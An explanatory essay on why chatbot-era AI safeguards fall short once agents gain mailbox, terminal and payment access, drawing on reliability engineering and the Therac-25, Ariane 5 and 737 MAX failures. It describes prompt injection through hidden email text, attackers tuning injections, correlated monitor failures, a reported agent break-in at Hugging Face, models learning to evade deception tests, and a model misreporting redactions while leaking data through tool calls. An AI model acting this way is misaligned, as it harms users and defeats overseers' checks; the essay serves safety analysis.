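# When acceptable safety engineering becomes inadequate as deployment stakes rise

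## Background: from chatbots to agents, and what "good enough" means

AI safety engineering is the work of keeping an AI system's failures from doing serious harm. How much of it a system needs depends on what the system can do. Take an office assistant that runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it. At first a manager asks it to draft a reply to a supplier, corrects a wrong date in the draft, and sends the message herself. A year later her company gives the assistant the password to her mailbox and access to a terminal, a text window for running commands on a computer. She tells it to clear the supplier backlog and goes to lunch. It reads two hundred messages, answers forty, and runs a script that changes the payments file.

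In its first year the assistant was a chatbot, an AI system whose output is text that a person reads before anything happens. It then became an agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person checking each. The model inside may be the same in both. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. Software passes the model some input, the model produces an action such as a command or a database query, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. In the survey's comparison of system types, a language model on its own has "textual impact only", while an agent changes its surroundings directly.

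An agent's access is the data, credentials, tools and networks it can reach, which here means the mailbox password and the terminal. Stakes are the worst credible harm from a failure, together with how often it could happen and whether anyone can undo it. For the drafting assistant, the worst harm was probably an embarrassing letter that the manager had skimmed. For the later assistant, it is a payment to a fraudster or a customer list emailed to a stranger, and the list can't be recalled.

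A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. The manager's reading of each draft was a safeguard, though her company might never have listed it as one. Assurance is the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company is the deployer, meaning that it uses another firm's model in its own systems. It may have a year's worth of assurance, but all of it is about drafts.

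Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international assessment of AI risks, has made the same distinction. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as saying at a discussion that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", whereas agents can work on a problem "for hours, days".

### What developers did for chatbots

Chatbot developers arrived at a fairly standard set of practices, the first of which was training the model to refuse harmful requests. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in plain terms. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores its response against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If a refusal scores well whenever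 someone asks for a bomb recipe, the model comes to refuse such requests. This tendency is weaker than a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, says users can still sometimes get around it by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

Filters are programs separate from the model that scan what the user types and what the model writes, and block what looks harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

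Developers also warn users that the system can make mistakes. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises people to treat the chatbot as "a first draft, not a final source". Such a notice doesn't prevent errors by itself, but relies on the reader to catch them. Similar notices have since been applied to agents. The June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini can make mistakes "like making purchases or sharing your data with third parties ...", and asks users to supervise it closely. A user can discard a false sentence after reading it, but by the time she notices an unwanted purchase, she has already paid for it.

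Developers test models before releasing them. OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of its GPT-4o model. The company later said that its testing process includes automated question sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests that can block a launch, and a trial on a small share of users. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do.

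After release, people read a sample of the conversations. Google says human reviewers look at "a subset of chats", judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. This review finds patterns and improves the next model, but it doesn't help the person who already got a bad answer.

The last practice is repairing a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout ran from Thursday to Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy,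 and users in the trial liked the new version.

### Why that was reasonable

None of these practices catches every failure, and developers knew it. They could accept this because a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only when someone believes it and acts on it. Readers could catch some of the errors that the filters and training missed. Harm also happened more slowly because people had to decide whether to act, so developers could take days to review transcripts and roll back a bad update.

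A reader who intends harm does not act as a safeguard, so developers put much of their refusal training and filtering into weapons, crime and abuse. Even in these cases, the reader still had to act on the text.

Leaky safeguards also had a benefit, according to OpenAI. *How we think about safety and alignment* defends what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching how it fails in use, and applying the lessons to the next one. There is some evidence for this approach in OpenAI's review of its first two years of selling access to its models, which found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, something laboratory testing would not have revealed. But the method only works while failures do little enough harm that developers can accept them as a way to learn. OpenAI acknowledges this. It expects that some future models may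 be too risky for general release, and it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

Chatbots could still cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists medical misdiagnoses, faulty legal briefs and financial losses among the documented results of AI errors. People tend to trust text that sounds confident, so the reader was a mediocre safeguard, though still much better than none.

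### What changes when the text becomes an action

Suppose a message in the manager's inbox contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. If the drafting assistant follows the instruction, the manager sees a strange draft and deletes it, whereas the agent sends the invoices. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, so a test that counted such mistakes would give both versions the same score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these attacks as particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

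A common safeguard is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. An agent in a good sandbox can delete every file it sees without harming anyone, but it cannot do much real work either. An assistant that answers suppliers, for example, has to be able to reach them. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the shift from chatbots to agents, describes a move toward agents that keep a workspace of files, terminals, browsers and permissions from one task to the next.

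Sandboxes matter most during testing, because developers often switch off the safeguards that ship with the released model to find out what it can do. A tester can't learn whether a model is able to break into a computer network if the model refuses to try. The tester needs to know because an attacker might talk the model past its refusals, or steal a copy and train them away. Such tests produced only alarming text when the model was a chatbot, but a capable agent without its refusals takes real actions on a real computer. The sandbox then has to prevent harm that several safeguards used to prevent together.

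### Adequacy as a relation

Whether a safety practice is adequate depends on how much harm its failures are assumed to cause. Calling a filter good enough means that the harm from what it lets through stays within what the people responsible are prepared to accept. If each miss starts to cause more harm, the filter can become inadequate even though its code and error rate haven't changed. Similarly, a bridge rated for ten-tonne lorries becomes inadequate when twenty-tonne lorries start using it, even if the bridge itself is in the same condition.

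Users can raise the stakes by bringing more serious problems to a chatbot, even if it is not an agent. In its review of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A little flattery matters more when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication than when they are polishing a cover letter.

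With agents there is a direct measurement. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put matched requests to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), first as plain chat and then with tools available, such as one for starting a wire transfer or fetching a patient's record. Twenty automatic rules flagged unsafe tool calls, for example a transfer with no approval attached. The researchers then took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and counted how often the same model made an unsafe call on the matching request once it had tools:

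divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Among the harmful requests each model refused in chat, the share on which it then made unsafe tool calls ranged from 10% to 52%. Qwen3-14B had the highest share. It refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, a respectable result, but then made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289. Command R 7B had the lowest share, but this somewhat overstates its safety, because it seldom used its tools on harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did.

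These models are fairly small, so the numbers should not be assumed to hold for the strongest commercial systems. The prompts in the tool setting also named the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the setting. Explicit safety reminders in the standing instructions narrowed the gap, but unevenly. Gemma 3 27B fell from 25% to 3%, while Qwen3-14B fell only from 63% to 39%.

Another experiment partly points the other way. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports training models only on written refusals, without any tool calls. In three of the models, the rate of tool calls on harmful requests still fell, by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models kept using tools for nearly all legitimate requests. The same training gave no clear result on other models. Refusal training therefore sometimes carries over from written refusals to tool use, but a developer cannot tell from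 the chat score whether it has.

The general claim should be equally strong. When stakes rise, some older practices will turn out to have had plenty of safety margin, but developers can no longer assume that any particular one does.

### The warning of 2023

In 2023, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues considered the systems they expected to come next. They treated agency as a matter of degree that depends on how complex a system's goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts, and how much it can do without supervision. They proposed seven practices. Deployers or users should check that the agent suits the task, and people should approve its more consequential actions. The agent should have cautious defaults and leave a record that its user can follow. A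 second AI system could monitor the agent. Outsiders should be able to trace an agent to a responsible person, and someone should always be able to turn it off.

Shavit and colleagues already treat adequacy as relative to the deployment. They ask deployers to establish that an agent is reliable across the conditions it will face, and they relax this requirement where the stakes are low and users know what to expect. They also recognise that good behaviour on single steps is weak evidence of reliability on long tasks, because rare errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a hundred-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time.

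The paper acknowledges gaps in its own proposals. A user who must approve many actions quickly may become a "rubber stamp". An agent that is allowed to send email could persuade a person to do something the agent itself is not allowed to do. A hidden instruction that hijacks an agent could also hijack the AI monitor that reads the same text. The paper also expresses doubt that existing sandboxes could hold highly capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made that doubt look much less theoretical. Finally, the paper states that none of its practices address attackers taking control of an agent, which it predicts will be a significant challenge.

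So no developer can fairly claim that the general problem was unforeseeable, though a paper that lists open questions does not establish whether anyone foresaw a particular failure. Shavit and colleagues concluded that society might have to agree on new practices each time a more capable class of AI systems arrived. They offered no test for recognising when one had.

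## How much evidence of safety a given level of harm requires

Older branches of engineering require more evidence of safety when a failure could do more harm. Engineers who build refinery shutdown systems or airliner flight controls ask what the worst failure would do. They use the answer to set how rarely the system may fail and how much checking it needs before anyone relies on it.

### Integrity levels

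IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that cuts off the fuel to an overheating furnace. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The bands for each level, shown below, come from Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*. An emergency shutdown may sit idle for years, so its band is the probability that it fails when needed. The band for flight controls is a rate of dangerous failures per hour because they work all the time.

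| Level | Chance of failing when needed (needed once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

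To find the required safety integrity level (SIL), engineers divide the tolerable frequency of an accident by the frequency of emergencies that could cause it. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor runs out of control about once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which is SIL 3. If houses are later built along the fence, an explosion would kill far more people. The operator will then tolerate only one in 200,000 years, so the unchanged shutdown system has to meet SIL 4.

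The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly sorts aircraft failures by their effect and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Under DO-178C, the main guidance for aviation software, a program gets a letter based on the worst effect its misbehavior could have on the aircraft, as Holloway and Graydon explain in *Explicate ’78* (2018).

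| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard | Ceiling per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

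An objective is something the developer has to show, for instance that tests cover the requirements. At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require a check by someone other than the person who did the work, compared with only 2 of the 26 at Level D.

A limit of one failure per billion hours is reasonable for a critical aircraft system. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each bring it down, each can occur at only a hundredth of that rate, or once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of such a failure in any one critical system, and each aircraft has many, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

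Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer whose design relies on a pilot to catch a fault must verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can respond in time. A company could check the same three things for a manager who is supposed to stop a bad payment.

### What a clean record proves

A company that runs an AI agent may have no grading of this kind, only a record of so many tasks without an accident. Simple statistics show how much such a record is worth. Let p be the chance of failure on one task. If p stays the same and the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

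(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An agent that has done 300 tasks without a failure could therefore still fail on one task in 100.

Suppose the office assistant has completed a million tasks without a failure. Its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. The company plans to give it 10 million tasks next year, so it should allow for up to 30 failures. If each failure is a duplicate order that costs $100 to sort out, the failures could cost up to $3,000, which is too little to justify delaying the project. If each is a $5 million payment to a fraudster, they could cost up to $150 million. The assistant and its record are the same in both cases. To bring the second figure down to $3,000 with the same confidence, the company would need 50 billion tasks without a failure, which would take 5,000 years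 at its planned rate.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, because the bound is only the highest rate that the record has not ruled out. A company may have good reasons to believe the rate is lower, but it is then relying on those reasons and should examine them.

The count is also accurate only if the people or programs doing the counting notice every failure. If they notice half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. They will usually record a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as a task without failure.

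### Long tasks

Rare errors compound over a long task, as Shavit and colleagues warned. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the formula for a program that handles n inputs with a chance p of failing on each:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

They had flight-control software in mind, which handles ten or more inputs a second. If an agent errs independently on 0.1% of its steps, its chance of making at least one error in a 500-step task is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, even though a 0.1% error rate sounds excellent for a single answer.

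For a 500-step task to fail at most 1% of the time, the agent can err on only about one step in 50,000. By the 3/n bound, the developer would need roughly 150,000 error-free steps to show that. That is as many steps as 300 error-free tasks contain, so testing the steps one by one saves no work.

The 39% is a rough guide, because agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and because errors cluster. One badly labelled file can cause errors in ten steps in a row. Clustering means that fewer tasks go wrong, but those that do contain more errors.

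### Why the record does not transfer

All these figures assume that next year's tasks resemble last year's. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that reliability is always specific to a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to measure it in one environment and predict it for another.

If the company starts sending contract disputes to the assistant, it has no record of how the assistant handles them, and a million replies to suppliers provide very little evidence. Giving the assistant new access, such as a payment tool, makes its old errors more harmful and also makes new kinds of errors possible. The company has no record of how often those occur either.

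Attackers break the assumption of independence altogether. An honest supplier writes his messages without regard to the model's weaknesses, but a thief tries one hidden instruction after another, perhaps on his own copy of the model, until he finds one that works. Only one wording in 100,000 may succeed, so random testing would almost certainly have missed it. He can then send that wording to every customer of the same product, and the failure rate on his messages may be close to 100%.

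Evidence that a model is safe may no longer hold once the developer changes it. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini would not assume that a repaired program was at least as reliable as it had been before the repair. A bad fix could make it less reliable by any amount, and they saw no way to rule that out except running the program again for a long time. A software fix may alter a few lines, but a new round of training can shift a model's behaviour on subjects its trainers never considered, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

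If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n, he should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last ten models were all safe, that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it applies only if the eleventh model is the same kind of thing as the first ten.

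A system with a long record of reliability can still fail. America's Bell telephone switches, which ran complex software, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### How far testing can go

In 1993 two pairs of researchers concluded that nobody could show by testing that software met the one-in-a-billion standard. If a tester runs one copy of a program that fails on average once in a billion hours, the expected wait for a failure is about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, one of the pairs, worked out a case ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would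 still take 114 years.

Testers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs and found that the last fault the testers had to remove would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

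Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They argued that an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run without failing for some time, say a thousand hours, should give even odds that it will run as long again. If he wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand, he must more or less believe the program will last that long before testing begins. This confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or a good record with similar products. They examined these sources and found that each helped a little, but that even together they fell well short of justifying that belief.

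Miss rates for redundant safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If they do, a filter that misses one attack in 1,000 and a second AI model that watches the agent and also misses one in 1,000 should together miss one in a million. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. An agent and its monitor may have more in common than 27 programmers, especially if the same company trained both.

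AI developers have an advantage that aircraft makers lacked in 1993. They can run a million copies of an agent in simulation, which would cut three billion hours of testing to about four months. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The strength of the evidence then depends on how accurate the simulation is and how well the results are graded. A grader for a flight-control program checks numbers, but a grader for an agent that has negotiated with forty suppliers has to judge whether the forty deals were any good. If it cannot recognise some kind of bad deal, the test provides no evidence about that kind, however long it runs.

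Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. By Butler and Finelli's own arithmetic, about 16 months of testing would meet their standard for a system that takes one input a day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that they had never meant to set a fixed limit, although other writers had credited them with one. How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. A nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control needs a vast network of programs.

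### What industry does instead

Aviation authorities have continued to approve software despite the limits of testing. The FAA acknowledges in its guidance that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it asks for careful development, with more care where a failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach in 1993, writing that the authorities demand a very low failure rate, cannot confirm that it has been achieved, and settle for "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 they were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level proves about the finished system. The standard recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest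 levels of reliability.

The rates in the first table are targets, and a certificate mostly shows how hard the developer worked toward them. That work may well succeed. Some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, but their makers learned this only after many copies had been used for a long time.

Another option is to rely less on the software. Under 1991 draft guidance, British nuclear inspectors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. The office assistant's owner can do the same. If the bank refuses any payment above $1,000 without a second signature, the 30 failures that a million clean tasks cannot rule out would cost at most $30,000 instead of $150 million. With the possible loss that much smaller, the company's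 existing evidence about the model is probably good enough.

### Whether these methods fit AI

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the development of superintelligent AI halted, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which compares AI with heavy industry. The engineer used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and speaks only in a personal capacity. According to the engineer, a well-run refinery will accept a yearly risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 that any single source will cause one death, and a much higher risk can shut the plant. Where an accident could poison a nearby city, assessors want several layers of protection, and the company does not start work that it cannot make safe enough. Refineries have decades of failure data and detailed models of what causes what, while AI developers have benchmarks. The engineer knew of no major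 AI laboratory that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

The engineer then puts human extinction on the same chart, using a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave it a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording. The engineer admits this comparison is weaker, because the refinery figure is a yearly one for a single source, while the survey collects opinions about a whole field with no time limit. But the engineer argues that the number can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Divided by a thousand, it would still be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, for a harm no refinery could cause. This won't persuade a reader who does not find extinction credible at all, but the complaint about benchmarks applies just as well to lost money and leaked records.

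The engineer also worries about hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until he needs it. If developers find in a test that a model deceives people, and then train it to pass that test, the model may become less deceptive or just better at passing tests. In the second case, its record improves because its failures have become harder to see.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who worked at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety, asks whether anyone can apply such methods to advanced AI. His old colleagues knew that a sensor had to report a quantity every so many milliseconds, within a stated error, under stated conditions. Byrnes imagines an AI that founds a company and runs it for years, and nobody could write a specification for that. Jeff Bezos had none when he started Amazon in 1994, and the cloud computing business that Amazon later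 built did not yet exist.

Byrnes argues that engineers don't know how to get the necessary assurance even if they specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. High scores on narrow tests don't reassure him much, because a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at speed in cold rain. He still considers these methods the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation, and he thinks researchers must find a way to apply them to AI. He and MIRI's engineer therefore agree more than they first seem to, since both hold that the standard is right and that AI is nowhere near meeting it.

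Byrnes writes about future systems that could outdo people at almost everything. Today's office assistant is an easier case, because its owner can specify at least part of what matters. "Never pay an account that is not on the supplier list" is a complete rule. An ordinary program between the assistant and the bank can enforce it, and engineers know how to test a program that small. Refineries similarly give the emergency shutdown its own sensors and valves, separate from the controls that run the plant. But somebody has to think of the harm beforehand. A supplier list would not stop the assistant from emailing the customer database to a stranger.

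Deployers can also start grading harms before this dispute ends, because a ranking doesn't need exact probabilities. According to MIRI's engineer, risk assessors in the oil industry round each likelihood to the nearest power of ten. Aviation software levels don't require even that, because they depend only on the worst effect. The manager's company could rank its assistant's powers in an afternoon without knowing how often the model gets any of them wrong. Drafting a reply would go near the bottom, emailing every customer higher up, and making unlimited payments at the top.

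The company can use the ranking to decide where to demand the most evidence, but not to decide what that evidence should be. In aviation, a Level A rating comes with 71 objectives for the developer to meet. Byrnes says he doesn't know what the equivalent would be for advanced AI.

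## How a sound safety assessment goes out of date

Suppose the company ranks its assistant's powers, tests each one according to its rank, and files the results. In March the assistant prepares payments and a clerk releases them. The company accepts a fairly high error rate because the clerk catches most mistakes. In June the clerk leaves, and a colleague lets the assistant release small payments itself. The model makes no more errors than before, but the clerk who made that error rate acceptable is gone, and nobody revisits the assessment.

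A safety assessment goes out of date when a change in the system, or in how people use it, makes one of the assessment's assumptions false and nobody reopens the assessment. An assessment can instead be wrong from the start. If the clerk had always released payments without looking at them, the error rate would have been too high in March as well. A better analysis in March would have revealed the clerk's carelessness, but catching the change in June required someone to notice that the assistant now had a different job. Investigators often find both kinds of failure, as they did in three well-documented accidents.

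### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL had reused software from two older machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

The two older machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were based on hospital equipment that worked without a computer. The computer only made them more convenient to use, and they kept their interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam when something is set wrongly. A programming mistake could therefore do little harm. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, relied more on software for safety, and chose not to duplicate all the interlocks.

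One of the software errors behind the later deaths was also in the Therac-20. It injured nobody there because the interlocks limited its effects, and AECL recognised it only after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's clean safety record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared some routines.

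AECL carried out a safety analysis of the new machine in March 1983. The analysts excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification. That analysis was wrong from the start. The assessment that had gone out of date was an older, mostly unwritten judgement that this software couldn't hurt anyone.

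AECL was slow to reopen the question even after the accidents. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the company blamed a small switch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. When a hospital in Tyler, Texas, reported an overdose in March, AECL suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found no fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, another patient there received an overdose. AECL recalled the machines in 1987 and added hardware safeguards.

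Leveson and Turner conclude that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". For the office assistant, the manager who read every draft served as the interlock. The comparison is weaker for repairs. A Therac-25 with its interlocks restored could still treat patients, but a company that has a manager approve every action loses much of the benefit of using an agent. Nor can a programmer fix the agent by correcting a faulty line of code, because no particular line makes a model follow an instruction hidden in an email.

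### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The system's design, especially its software, was nearly the same as on Ariane 4.

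The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an overflow error. They protected four and left three unprotected, to limit the load on the computer and because they believed those three would stay well within range. The horizontal variable, one of those three, stayed within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster.

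The calculation wasn't useful in flight. It aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

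The project partners had several chances to find the problem. They agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. They had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they substituted software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified.

When the number overflowed, the backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later because it ran the same software. Shutting down is sensible when one computer has a random hardware fault and a working spare is available. Here no spare was left, and the main computer mistook the active unit's diagnostic message for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

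This is the clearest of the three cases because software that was safe on Ariane 4 caused the loss of the first Ariane 5. Still, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the original engineers hadn't fully worked out what values the variable could take after lift-off. Ariane 4 was safe for a reason nobody had properly established, and a later team can hardly recheck an assumption it doesn't know about. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check each against the limits of the equipment.

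That advice would be harder to follow for someone deploying an assistant that must answer whatever its suppliers write. Ariane 5's trajectory data was available before launch, and engineers reproduced the failure after the accident by running a simulation with the actual flight data. Nobody can specify in advance all the messages the assistant will receive. Adversaries might also search for messages that make it fail, whereas nobody was searching for the speed that would cause the overflow in Ariane 5's software.

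### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners don't normally meet. An internal Boeing email from May 2014 rated an MCAS failure as "minor" if a light warned the pilots and "major" if it didn't. On the FAA's scale, "minor" means discomfort and "major" means distress and possible injuries.

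In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The system could activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, Boeing's earlier version for an Air Force tanker had at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation, and could be stopped by pulling back on the stick.

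Boeing's former chief project engineer told the committee's staff that a change to MCAS would require updated certification plans. A panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that neither the plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the system's expansion to lower speeds. It concluded that "the design assumptions were not adequately reviewed, updated, or validated" (Claims Journal, *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall*, 2019). In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS forced two aircraft into dives from which their pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people.

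Boeing disputes part of this account. It says it told the FAA many times that the design had changed, and that FAA staff watched the expanded system in flight tests. If so, the old assessment stayed in place even though people at the FAA knew about the change, so telling a regulator about a change does not ensure that it reconsiders what it approved.

Some people at Boeing had a reason to prefer less scrutiny, so forgetfulness doesn't explain everything. In 2013, three years before the redesign, a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". This doesn't show that anyone decided to hide the later increase to 2.5 degrees.

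MCAS had one limit, measured in degrees, and anyone comparing the two designs could see that it had gone up. An agent may be given a password one month and access to a shared folder the next, and no single number measures the increase. Aviation also had a certification file that someone should have updated, while a company using an agent may have no such file.

### What chatbot practice took for granted

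Chatbot safeguards rested on at least six assumptions, all roughly true of a system that only wrote text. The most important was that a person would read the output before anything happened. An agent may act first and show the person only a written answer afterward, and that answer can be misleading. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools for handling data such as patient records and company passwords. In some runs, GPT-5.2 redacted sensitive details in its written answer but included them in full in a tool call, so a manager who checked only the answer would have thought the details were protected.

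Developers also counted on being able to undo mistakes. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but withdrawing a model doesn't bring back money it has paid out or files it has deleted. A model that can identify an action as dangerous may also still take it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on risky situations, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered. The models identified the risk more than 98% of the time when the situation was described to them, but acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases when they were placed in the middle of the same tasks and asked for the next action.

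Those models are old now, and the 328 cases came from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The models' knowledge did help when a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action using a plain description of the situation, which raised GPT-4o's share of safe results from 9% to 72%. But a developer who had only quizzed these models about dangerous actions would have learned little about whether the models would take those actions.

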